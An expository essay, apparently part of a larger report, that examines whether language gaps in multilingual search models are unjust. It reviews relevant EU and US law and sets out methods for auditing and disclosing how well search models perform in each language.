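Nobody decided that the web should hold so much more English than Yoruba, so it may seem wrong to call the result an injustice.

In a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two reasons for objecting to inequality. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others, whatever the cause. Deontic egalitarians object to inequality only when it results from wrongdoing. A language gap that doesn't result from wrongdoing can still be bad on the telic view, but it isn't unjust on the deontic view.

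The gap is partly the result of human decisions, though, which matters on the deontic view. British colonial rule made English the language of government and higher schooling in Nigeria, which left fewer occasions to write in Yoruba. Developers also make choices, such as the XLM-R team's sampling rates and the mContriever team's decision to leave out Persian. Lack of data explains part of most gaps, and decisions like these explain another part.

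An organisation can have a duty to fix a problem it did not cause. A library that inherits a building without a ramp did not choose to exclude wheelchair users, but only the library can install a ramp. Similarly, only search companies can improve their own models, but this is not true of the shortage of web pages in some languages.

### A weak service or none

On a common philosophical account, an action harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On this account, a free search engine that works moderately well in Amharic harms no Amharic speaker, even if it works much better in English. Criticising the search company for the gap might also encourage it to drop Amharic.

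The objection is strong where people had no search in their language before, but often they did. A news archive that replaces BM25 with one of the multilingual models that did worse on the Amharic headline test leaves its users worse off than before, which is harm in the strictest sense. A chatbot that answers from the wrong passages may also be worse than one that doesn't search at all, as the experiment with the Emirati law website suggested.

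If a weak search service is still better than none, "harm" may be the wrong word, but the gap could still be unfair. A school that teaches boys well and girls badly may leave the girls better educated than no school would, but it still treats them unfairly because it could teach both well.

### Cost and the limits of what is possible

No one can be obliged to do the impossible, and no known method would give Oromo speakers results as good as those in English, because so little Oromo text is available. The gap could be closed for other languages, but only with money that could be spent on something else.

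American civil rights lawyers have a procedure for weighing such trade-offs. *Discriminatory Denial of Service* (Brody and Bickford, 2020) proposes a model law against discrimination by businesses, including online ones, with a three-step test. The complainant must first show that a business's action has a disparate impact, meaning disproportionate harm to a protected group. The business can then show that the action is necessary for a substantial and legitimate interest. Even then, the complainant can win by showing that another practice would serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect.

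The test works reasonably well as an ethical guide to search, whatever its legal status. Suppose Amharic speakers complain about a news archive that runs Harrier, a multilingual model, without adaptation. The archive replies that one model for all languages is cheaper to run than dozens. The complainants point out that fine-tuning Harrier on Amharic pairs is cheap and closed most of its gap with an Amharic-only model, so the archive's defence looks weak.

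An Oromo speaker who made the same complaint would have a harder time, because most of the remedies need text or translators that Oromo lacks. The provider's size also matters, since hiring native speakers to write training questions would be a minor expense for Google but more than many volunteer projects could afford.

Even Brody and Bickford's model law lists ethnicity and national origin as protected characteristics, but not language. A complainant would have to show that a gap between languages disadvantages an ethnic or national group, which is easy for Yoruba and much harder for a language with speakers of many origins, such as Swahili.

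### Second languages and who should learn them

Many speakers of low-resource languages also read English, French or Arabic, and some would choose to search in those languages anyway. For them the loss is smaller than a benchmark suggests. But switching languages does not always help, as the Emirati law questions showed.

In *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs asks whether it is fair to expect people to switch languages. He welcomes the spread of English as a shared language because it lets people in different countries, including poor ones, argue and organise together. But he thinks the present arrangement is unjust in three ways.

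The most obvious injustice is that people who learn English also make it more useful for native speakers, who contribute nothing to the effort. Van Parijs proposes that each group should bear the burden in proportion to its benefits. Suppose learning English takes a group of Amharic speakers 60 units of effort and brings them 100 units of benefit, while English speakers gain 50 units from being able to talk to them. The total benefit is 150, so each group should bear 0.4 units of the burden per unit of benefit. That is 40 for the Amharic speakers and 20 for the English speakers, who would therefore owe the Amharic speakers a transfer of 20.

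Van Parijs doubted that English-speaking countries would agree to pay, and suggested that other countries could compensate themselves by using English-language material online for free. Multilingual training already does something similar, since Longpre and colleagues found that text by English speakers improves models for many other languages. But this benefit is small compared with the time and money it takes to learn a language, and companies collect the revenue from the models.

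He also objects to unequal opportunities, since native English speakers have an advantage in jobs and debates, and to unequal respect for different languages. On his view, a language community can protect its standing by making its language the medium of schooling and public life in its own territory, if its members are willing to accept the disadvantages.

Van Parijs's theory only partly supports the complaint about search. It implies that people who must search in a second language deserve some compensation, and good search in their own language could be one form of it. A mixed ranking that always puts English pages first would also fail to respect other languages equally, even if every reader understood English. But he does not think justice requires every service to exist in every language, and his proposal offers little protection to a language without a territory of its own.

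### Equal quality, a sufficient minimum, or priority

People who agree that a gap is unfair may still disagree about what would be fair. Suppose a company can release one of three models. The table shows invented figures for the share of searches in each language that put a good result in the top ten, assuming the tests are equally difficult.

| Model | English | Hindi | Oromo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
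| A | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.653 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.647 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 |

A company that looks only at the average picks model A, while one that requires equal quality picks model C, the only model with no gap. But C is no better than A for Oromo speakers and far worse for everyone else.

Parfit called this problem the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in at least one respect, because it would remove the inequality between blind and sighted people. Parfit thought many people would find this hard to accept. Telic egalitarians can answer that equality is one value among several, so levelling down is better in one respect but worse overall. Deontic egalitarians avoid the objection because they don't claim that equality is good in itself.

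Levelling down is a practical risk in search. One training method made a system more consistent across languages but lowered its quality in all 24 of them. PEER can also, by design, give poor results a high score. When a system finds none of the existing documents at a given relevance level, Yang, Jänich and their co-authors set the score for that level to 1, the maximum, and describe the result as fair "albeit ineffective". If only relevant documents count, a search engine that finds none of them gets a perfect score.

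Under a standard of sufficiency, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), what matters morally is that each person has enough, regardless of whether some have more. If 0.50 is enough, only model B meets the standard. If the minimum is 0.60, models A and B both leave Oromo below it, and counting the languages above the minimum shows no difference between them, even though Oromo searches succeed far more often with B.

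Parfit himself was drawn to the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it is. Unlike an egalitarian, someone who holds this view cares about how badly off people are in absolute terms and not about the distance between them. One simple way to express it is to add up the square roots of the scores, because a square root rises faster at low values:

- A: √0.90 + √0.66 + √0.40 = 2.394
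- B: √0.80 + √0.62 + √0.52 = 2.403
- C: 3 · √0.40 = 1.897

Model B narrowly comes first. But this sum counts each language equally, and priority is usually about people. If there are 100 English searchers, 30 Hindi searchers and 2 Oromo searchers, weighting by these numbers gives A 120.5 and B 114.5, so A comes first. Small languages do badly under a moderate form of priority, but if the worst off get absolute priority, B comes first however few Oromo searchers there are. Parfit's view was moderate, since he allowed large enough benefits to better-off people to outweigh smaller benefits to the worst off.

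The standards also require different evidence. Testing for equal quality requires scores that are comparable across languages, which raw benchmark results are not. Giving priority to the worst off also requires comparable scores, at least to establish who they are. A minimum is easier to check within one language, for example by asking Amharic speakers to find a local crisis line and counting how many succeed.

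For searchers, a minimum quality for essential subjects combined with priority for the worst-served languages seems more defensible than equal quality, because better search for English speakers usually takes nothing away from Amharic speakers. But the gap itself can sometimes cause harm. If English speakers find a scholarship announcement a week earlier, for example, Amharic speakers may miss the places even though their own search has not changed.

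For documents, equality is more appropriate. A ranked list has only one first place, so moving an English page up moves another page down. Treating equally relevant pages alike, whatever their language, spreads attention among them without necessarily reducing the total. PEER is based on the same principle.

### When a provider advertises a language

A provider that advertises support for a language has less excuse for poor results in it. A developer in Addis Ababa who reads that a model supports Amharic may choose it over BM25 or a smaller model built for Amharic. The model should then be compared with the search tool she would otherwise have used, so the argument that a weak service is better than none mostly fails. Scarce data is also a weaker excuse, because the provider could have tested the model in Amharic before listing the language as supported.

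Saying that a model "supports" a language can mean that the training data included some text in the language, that the tokeniser can represent the script, or that someone tested the model and found that it worked. A buyer will probably assume the last. The gap between these meanings can be large, as the visual search models' poor results on Telugu pages suggest.

A strict duty to provide equal quality in every advertised language could lead companies to delete small languages from their lists without changing the models, or to filter those languages out entirely. A duty to make accurate claims carries less of this risk, because a provider can meet it by publishing the Amharic score.

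Consumer law already contains such a duty. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado for advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The agency said the tool was 53% accurate in tests on general text and that the company had trained it only on academic writing. A company that claims to support a language without testing it could face similar criticism, though "supports Amharic" is harder to disprove than a percentage. The EU directive also protects only consumers. The developer who buys an embedding model is a business, and the Amharic speaker who uses her app may never have seen the advertisement.

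### Language in European law

Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on several grounds, including language. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a European Parliament recruitment notice for drivers that accepted only English, French or German as the applicant's second language, because the Parliament had not shown that the job required those languages.

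The Charter mostly does not bind private companies directly. The Court has allowed individuals to rely on Article 21 against a private employer in a case about religion, but EU legislation already covered that field. No general EU law forbids companies from discriminating by language when they sell services.

The closest substitute is the Race Equality Directive of 2000, which applies to private sellers of goods and services. It forbids indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage without a good justification. Poor search results in Yoruba could fit this description. But the directive does not list language, and in 2017 the Court held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, so a claim based on language alone would probably face the same difficulty.

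Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which covers 46 countries, also bans discrimination based on language, but only in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights. A separate protocol, which many countries have not ratified, extends the ban further. In the *Belgian Linguistic* case of 1968, French-speaking parents in Dutch-speaking areas argued that the state should fund schools in French. The European Court of Human Rights held that the right to education does not include schooling in the language of one's choice. But it found one rule discriminatory because it kept some children out of French-language schools near Brussels based on where their parents lived, while Dutch-language schools there had no such restriction.

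A later case dealt more directly with access to information. A landlord in Sweden had evicted an Iraqi family for refusing to remove a satellite dish, which they used to watch television in Arabic and Farsi. In 2008 the Court ruled that the eviction had violated the family's freedom to receive information, even though the dispute began with a private landlord. However, the family only wanted to keep using a service that already existed. The two cases suggest that European judges are more willing to protect people's access to material in their own language than to order anyone to provide it.

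The Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further, requiring search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Google Search and Bing, to assess the systemic risks of their services every year. These risks include negative effects on fundamental rights, such as freedom of information and the ban on discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter. The assessment must consider regional and linguistic aspects, and the company must take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce the risks it finds. Independent auditors check compliance, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

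A regulator could therefore ask Google whether Maltese or Irish speakers get markedly worse results than English speakers, and what the company is doing about it. But the DSA sets no minimum quality for results in any language and gives individual searchers no right to better ones. It also leaves out smaller search engines and companies that only sell embedding models.

### United States law after the 2025 changes

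American federal law has never had a general ban on language discrimination by businesses. Claims have instead relied on national origin, which civil rights law protects.

Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination in places open to the public. According to Verdict's *Another Strike Against § 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (2020), the examples in Title II are all physical facilities, so it may not cover search engines. Section 230, which shields online platforms from many claims about other people's content, is another obstacle. In 2017 a federal appeals court relied on it to reject a Sikh organisation's discrimination claim against Facebook, which had blocked the group's page in India.

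Title VI of the same Act covers any programme that receives federal funding, including hospitals, schools and universities but usually not search companies. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court held that San Francisco's schools violated Title VI by giving Chinese-speaking pupils no help with English. Federal agencies also had regulations against disparate impact, and after a 2000 order by President Clinton, they published guidance on serving people with limited English.

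Most of this no longer applies. In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language and revoked the 2000 order, and in April he ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact wherever possible. The Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), a memorandum from the Attorney General in July, states that language proficiency is not interchangeable with race or national origin. Language can still count as a pretext for national-origin discrimination, but only with proof of intent. The memorandum also encourages agencies to consider machine translation for people with limited English, which would make the quality of language technology matter more to them.

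The Attorney General describes *Lau* as overruled. Chu, Meng and Vargas (2025), three members of Congress, call this false in a letter to the president. The disagreement is about *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's decision to offer its driving test only in English. The Supreme Court ruled that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination, which contradicts *Lau*'s reading of the law. It also ruled that private citizens cannot sue under the disparate-impact regulations, but it assumed without deciding that those regulations were valid.

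On December 10, 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed the disparate impact provisions from its Title VI regulations, including a ban on methods "which have the effect of subjecting individuals to discrimination". It will now pursue the organisations it funds only when discrimination is intentional. Other departments followed in 2026. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported the transport department's change in June, and Ma's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported the education department's in July. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a final rule at the health department.

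A federal judge has also barred the government from enforcing certain disparate-impact requirements against Louisiana entities (Dickerson, *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations*, September 2026). In early November, the government withdrew guidance that included protections for pupils learning English (The EDU Ledger, *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents*, 2026).

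These changes matter for search because language gaps are almost always unintended. A hospital whose chatbot retrieves poorly in Amharic has a neutral policy with an unequal effect, which disparate impact used to cover. Anyone relying on Title VI now has to show that the hospital meant to treat Ethiopian patients worse. Some duties remain. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* argues that the July 2025 memorandum binds only federal agencies and leaves funded organisations' obligations intact. The departments' later rules have weakened that argument wherever the obligation rested on disparate impact.

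### State law and the remaining gaps

California law comes closest to covering the problem. California Legislature's *SB 600* (2015) added "primary language" to the characteristics protected by the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which applies to all businesses in the state. According to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights at Business Establishments* (2025), a company may not give someone inferior service because of their primary language. Brody and Bickford found that the Act applies to online businesses, and many large technology companies have their headquarters in California.

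However, SB 600 does not require businesses to provide services in languages other than English, beyond what other laws demand. A company may therefore offer no Amharic search at all. The text is less clear on whether it may offer bad Amharic search, but proving discrimination would be difficult. In a case about a company's website that a blind man could not use, a state appeals court held that the discriminatory effect of a neutral website is not enough to show intent under the Act, even if the company knew of the effect and did nothing (opinion available on Cetient, a legal research site). A search company that knows its Amharic results are poor could make the same defence.

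Colorado nearly went further with its 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful differential impact on people with limited proficiency in English, as a later bill from the Colorado General Assembly shows. The state replaced the law before it took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the replacement starts on January 1, 2027, and keeps duties of disclosure and record-keeping for systems used in consequential decisions. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the replacement drops the duty to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Ordinary web search would probably fall outside both versions, because ranking pages is not a decision about someone's job, loan or medical care.

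Most speakers of Amharic, Yoruba and Oromo live outside Europe and the United States. Ethiopia's constitution and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights prohibit discrimination by language, but they mainly govern the conduct of states. The DSA covers only risks within the EU. Oromo speakers in Ethiopia and Germany can get poor results from the same search engine running the same model, but the company's mandatory risk assessment covers only the speakers in Germany.

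## How to audit and report language gaps

The Digital Services Act requires large search engines to assess risks that vary by language, but it does not specify how to measure a language gap. Developers choosing an embedding model often start with a public leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score across many tests. A good average can hide poor results in some languages, and most languages have few or no search tests.

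### What an average leaves out

MTEB, a collection of tests for embedding models, has the best-known leaderboard. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) extended it to more than 500 tests in over 250 languages, or over 1,000 languages if bitext mining, the task of matching sentences with their translations, is included. Volunteers built the collection and earned points towards co-authorship, with 2 for adding a dataset and 4 for each new language in it. This rewarded adding languages more than adding tests for languages already covered, and the number of tests per language is very uneven.

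| Language | All tests | Search tests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 303 | 92 |
| German | 58 | 18 |
| Hindi | 38 | 10 |
| Yoruba | 16 | 3 |
| Amharic | 14 | 1 |
| Welsh | 8 | 0 |

Only 18 of the 132 tests in the main multilingual ranking are search tests. When the benchmark came out, multilingual-e5-large-instruct ranked first overall, but GritLM-7B, which has more than ten times as many parameters, had a higher average on search (58.3 against 57.1).

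The models' ranking also depends on the region. The table gives each model's average score out of 100 and its rank among 12 models on three selections of tests.

| Selection | multilingual-e5-large-instruct | GritLM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All languages | 63.2 (1st) | 60.9 (2nd) |
| European languages | 62.2 (2nd) | 63.0 (1st) |
| Indic languages | 70.2 (1st) | 60.2 (5th) |

GritLM-7B ranked worse and less consistently in languages with fewer native speakers. Enevoldsen and colleagues attribute the difference between it and the E5 model to pre-training. GritLM-7B builds on a model trained mostly on English text, while E5 builds on the multilingual model XLM-R.

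The rules for accepting tests may also have affected which languages were included. The organisers ran two small multilingual models on each new test and looked more closely if both scored near chance, since that can indicate bad data. But a good test in a language that both models handle badly would produce the same result. The organisers consulted people who knew the language where they could and kept some tests that failed the check, but the check could still have excluded some of the languages with the largest gaps.

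### How stable the rankings are

A ranking is more trustworthy if it survives small changes in the method. In *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) re-ranked the models in 15 ways using the leaderboard's scores from December 2025. They repeated the rankings after removing redundant tests, those on which the models' scores were almost perfectly correlated.

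The correlation between these rankings and the leaderboard's own ranged from 0.50 to 0.92 across five languages for search, and from 0.93 to 0.97 for text classification. Agreement was lowest in English, probably because English has the most tests, which leaves the most room for their results to differ.

Most languages do not have enough tests for such a check. Of the 1,037 languages in the data, 798 had only one test, usually of bitext mining. According to Hugging Face's *MMTEB* page, one of those tests consists of partial Bible translations in 829 languages. For many languages, the leaderboard may therefore measure only how well a model matches Bible verses.

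Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models*, published in August, examined 12 Slavic languages in the same data. Bosnian and Belarusian had no search test, six languages had one, and Serbian, Bulgarian, Czech and Russian had two. The researchers proposed an Evidence Strength Score for each language and task:

ESS = ¼ · ( min(n/5, 1) + q/n + RS + DS )

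Here n is the number of tests and q is the number of groups after redundant tests are combined. RS is 1 if there are enough independent tests to compare ranking methods, and DS is 1 if one test can also be swapped for a similar one; otherwise each is 0. A language with one search test scores (0.2 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.30, and a language with two independent tests scores 0.60.

The score for three tests that all duplicate each other is 0.23, lower than for a single test, even though extra tests cannot reduce the evidence. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues also warn that the score does not measure statistical confidence. It is best used as a rough label for how much testing a language has had.

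When a language has few tests, a model's ranking can look more certain than it is. In all six languages with one search test, including Polish and Ukrainian, the model LaBSE-ru-turbo had a perfect score for consistency, which was almost inevitable because one test produces only one ranking. In the languages with two tests, other models came first. The comparison also excluded any model trained on the test data, leaving 52 models for search and 88 to 109 for the other tasks, so the winner was not necessarily the best model available.

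An auditor can often find more evidence than a leaderboard uses. MMTEB's full collection has 18 Polish search tests, but its multilingual leaderboard includes one. Some of the others are probably machine translations, which the leaderboard excludes.

### The steps of an audit

An audit begins with a list of the languages the provider claims to support. The list should give each language's script and dialect, because "Arabic" could mean Modern Standard Arabic or Moroccan Arabic, and Hindi speakers type in both Devanagari and Latin letters. Every claimed language should stay in the report, marked "not tested" if no test exists, since a provider could otherwise raise its average score by leaving out a difficult language.

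The auditor then chooses tests for each language. Questions written by native speakers, on subjects that users will search for, give the best evidence of how well the system works in that language. Raw scores on these tests are not comparable between languages, so a claim that the system works better in one language than another needs a parallel test or a reference. Systems that rank documents in several languages in one list also need a test of document fairness, such as PEER.

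An audit should use tests that the model has not trained on. Enevoldsen and colleagues removed MS MARCO and another popular training set from their newer English benchmark for this reason, and the small English models that had trained on them did worse. If a language has no test, native speakers can write one, and a test needs far fewer questions than a training set.

The next step is to add two comparison systems, BM25 as a floor and an in-language reference as a target. BM25 works as a floor only if the software splits words correctly in the language being tested. In the Amharic study by Alemneh and colleagues, the best unadapted multilingual model fell between the two, scoring 19% below the Amharic-only reference.

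Many languages have no such reference. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, offer a statistical substitute, which they tried on language models and not on search. They assume that a score is a sum of separate effects:

score = overall mean + language effect + test effect + model effect + error

They estimate these effects from many models and tests. Adding the mean, the language effect and the test effect gives the "performance potential", the score expected from a typical model. Dividing a model's actual score by the potential shows how the model compares with a typical one.

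This corrects for some languages having only easy tests. In the data that Hu and colleagues used, Haitian Creole appeared in only one test, on which models generally score high. It ranked among the ten best-served languages by simple average, but 34th after the correction.

The potential is a poor substitute for an in-language reference, though, because it depends on how well existing models perform. If every model is bad at Oromo, the potential for Oromo is low, and a bad model can reach 100% of it. Suppose the estimated potential for a language is 0.50 and a system built for that language could score 0.75. A model that scores 0.45 is 10% below the potential but 40% below what that system could score.

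### Confidence intervals

The leaderboard scores that Gjorgjevikj and colleagues analysed carry no measure of uncertainty, which matters most for languages with small tests. If the scores of individual queries have a standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval for the average over n queries is approximately:

average ± 1.96 · s / √n

Suppose s, the standard deviation of per-query scores, is 0.35, a plausible value for nDCG@10. The 95% margin of error is then ±0.063 for the 119 Yoruba questions in MIRACL and ±0.008 for the 6,800 queries of the Amharic test. A difference of 0.03 between two models could easily be due to chance in Yoruba but not in Amharic.

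Comparing two systems on the same queries usually gives a narrower confidence interval, because both are tested on the same hard questions. To calculate the interval, the auditor can draw queries at random from the test, with repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, and then calculate the shortfall on that sample. After the auditor repeats this a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. It reflects only the choice of queries, so it can't be used to detect missing labels or bad translations.

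If a model were equally good in 100 languages and each were tested with 119 queries, the lowest of the 100 scores would typically be about 0.08 below the true value by chance alone. An auditor should therefore test the lowest-scoring language again on new queries before publishing the size of its gap.

### An invented example

The figures below are invented nDCG@10 scores for a model advertised as supporting four languages, W to Z, with s again set to 0.35.

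| Language | Queries | BM25 | Model | 95% interval | In-language reference | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.685–0.715 | 0.72 | 3% |
| X | 800 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.636–0.684 | 0.72 | 8% |
| Y | 300 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.70 | 14% |
| Z | 120 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.44–0.56 | 0.75 | 33% |
| Average | | | 0.615 | | | |

An advertisement might give only the average of 0.615. A fair summary would add that the model does worst in language Z, where it scores 33% below the reference. If the reference score is exact, the interval for that shortfall is 25% to 42%. BM25 also scores higher than the model in Z, but the test is too small to be sure of that difference from these intervals alone, so the auditor should compare the two query by query.

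Z scores 0.20 below W even though Z's test is slightly easier, with its reference reaching 0.75 compared with 0.72 for W. Raw scores alone would therefore understate the problem in Z.

Suppose a rival model scores 0.66, 0.63, 0.60 and 0.57 in the four languages. Its average is also 0.615, so a leaderboard would show a tie. But the rival beats BM25 in Z, and its largest shortfall is 24%. Speakers of W and X would be better off with the original model, and speakers of Z with the rival.

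### Weighting by speakers

A provider might object that a simple average gives a language with 5 million speakers as much weight as one with 500 million. Weighting by speakers fixes this, but then small languages barely affect the average. If W, X, Y and Z have 500, 100, 30 and 5 million speakers, the weighted average is 0.687 for the original model and 0.652 for the rival. If the original model stopped working in Z altogether, its weighted average would fall only to 0.683.

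The number of current users is an even worse weight. Few people search in a language that the system handles badly, so poor quality would reduce the weight of the languages it affects. Speaker counts avoid this problem, but they include people who prefer to search in another language.

Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, recommend choosing models on principles from economics and social choice theory, especially Rawlsian fairness. The philosopher John Rawls judged unequal arrangements by how they treat the worst off. In the example, this principle favours the rival model because its worst language does better than the other model's.

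A strict version of this rule would accept a large loss for speakers of W in return for a tiny gain in Z, and one faulty test could decide the choice. Publishing a weighted average, a simple average and the worst shortfall side by side lets readers apply their own view of fairness, though the full table matters more than any of these three figures.

### Who sets the acceptable shortfall

The acceptable limit for a language gap depends on what people are searching for, since a 14% shortfall may hardly matter for films but be serious for medicines. The provider benefits from a generous limit, so someone else should help set it. A hospital that buys a search tool could set the limit with patients who speak the languages concerned, and a regulator could do so for a large search engine. Setting the limit before testing prevents anyone from choosing one to fit the results.

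The auditor, not the provider, should choose the reference system and publish its name and score. Otherwise, a provider could meet a 10% limit on the gap by comparing its model with a weak in-language system.

BM25 is an easier minimum to agree on, because speakers of a language have little reason to use a model for monolingual search if it does worse than BM25 in that language. Most of the unadapted multilingual models in the Amharic study would have fallen below this minimum.

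### Auditing live search logs

Benchmarks use questions that researchers have collected, while a search company can also log what its users type and click. These logs reflect real needs, but different groups search for different things. If Amharic speakers reword their queries more often than English speakers, the cause could be worse results or harder questions.

Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, which compared age groups and genders on Microsoft's Bing. They used two weeks of logs from English-speaking users in the United States, covering 32 million result-page views by 4 million people. They estimated satisfaction from four signals: whether people reformulated the query, how many results they clicked, how many clicks led to more than 30 seconds on a page, and a combined score called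 graded utility. On all four, older users appeared more satisfied than younger ones, while men and women hardly differed.

The team then used three methods to separate satisfaction from other differences between the groups:

- Matching compares people who typed the same query, saw the same top results and settled on the same page. It controls for the most, but only 1.2 million views met the conditions, mostly from popular searches for a particular website.
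- A multilevel model estimates the effect of age and gender while allowing for a query's topic and difficulty. It works on all kinds of queries but ignores what the person was looking for.
- Pairwise comparison takes two people from different groups who typed the same query and records which was more satisfied, but only if their signals differ by a wide margin.

After matching, most of the age difference disappeared. The other two methods still found older users slightly more satisfied. Mehrotra and colleagues saw a similar pattern in data from a panel of users of a competing search engine. They suspect the pattern comes from remaining differences between the age groups, not from the quality of the results.

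A language audit could not copy these methods directly. Amharic and English speakers rarely type the same query and should not see the same results, so strict matching is possible only for a few searches, such as brand names. Translated queries are a looser match. Mehrotra and colleagues estimated difficulty by ranking each group's queries from easy to hard and averaging each query's positions across groups. If two languages share no queries, there are no positions to average, and the method would have to assume that both languages' queries are equally hard overall.

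Reading time is another weak signal. Someone who reads English as a second language may spend 30 seconds finding out that a page is useless, and the log would record a success. People who have given up searching in their own language do not appear in that language's logs.

The company can avoid some of these problems by comparing people with themselves or assigning them at random. It could compare bilingual users' searches in each language, though these users probably choose the language to suit the question. A better option is to give a randomly chosen half of its Amharic searchers a model adapted to Amharic and leave the other half with the existing one. Any reliable difference between the groups would then come from the model. This would show how much of the shortfall the company could remove, but not how Amharic search compares with English.

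Only the search company can run most of these audits. The outside panel data on Bing's competitor included clicks but not the more detailed signals, so the audit of that competitor had to use a cruder version of the pairwise method.

### What providers disclose about each language

Developers differ widely in what they publish about individual languages. The developers of XLM-R and GTE multilingual base published the amount of training data for each language, and IBM published a score for each of MIRACL's 18 languages. CodeFuse AI's general warning that ML-Embed's performance may vary by language does not help a developer decide whether to use the model for Amharic.

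Hu and colleagues found that many multilingual benchmarks publish only averages across languages, and they ask researchers to publish the score for each language. This takes little extra work for open models. MMTEB's public results include scores for separate languages, and its software can select, for example, all French search tests on legal texts.

A useful model card would include the audit table and describe the training data for each language. The ALEE results suggest that fine-tuning data deserves as much attention as pre-training text. The card should separate questions written by native speakers from machine translations and synthetic examples, because a million translated pairs may help less than a few thousand real ones.

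Companies may regard the exact amount of text they use in each language as a trade secret. A buyer could still see which languages are likely to be weak from broad bands, such as fewer than 10 million tokens or more than a billion. For small languages, even a band can be wrong, because software often mislabels the language of web pages. Someone who reads the language should check a sample of the text before the provider publishes the amount.
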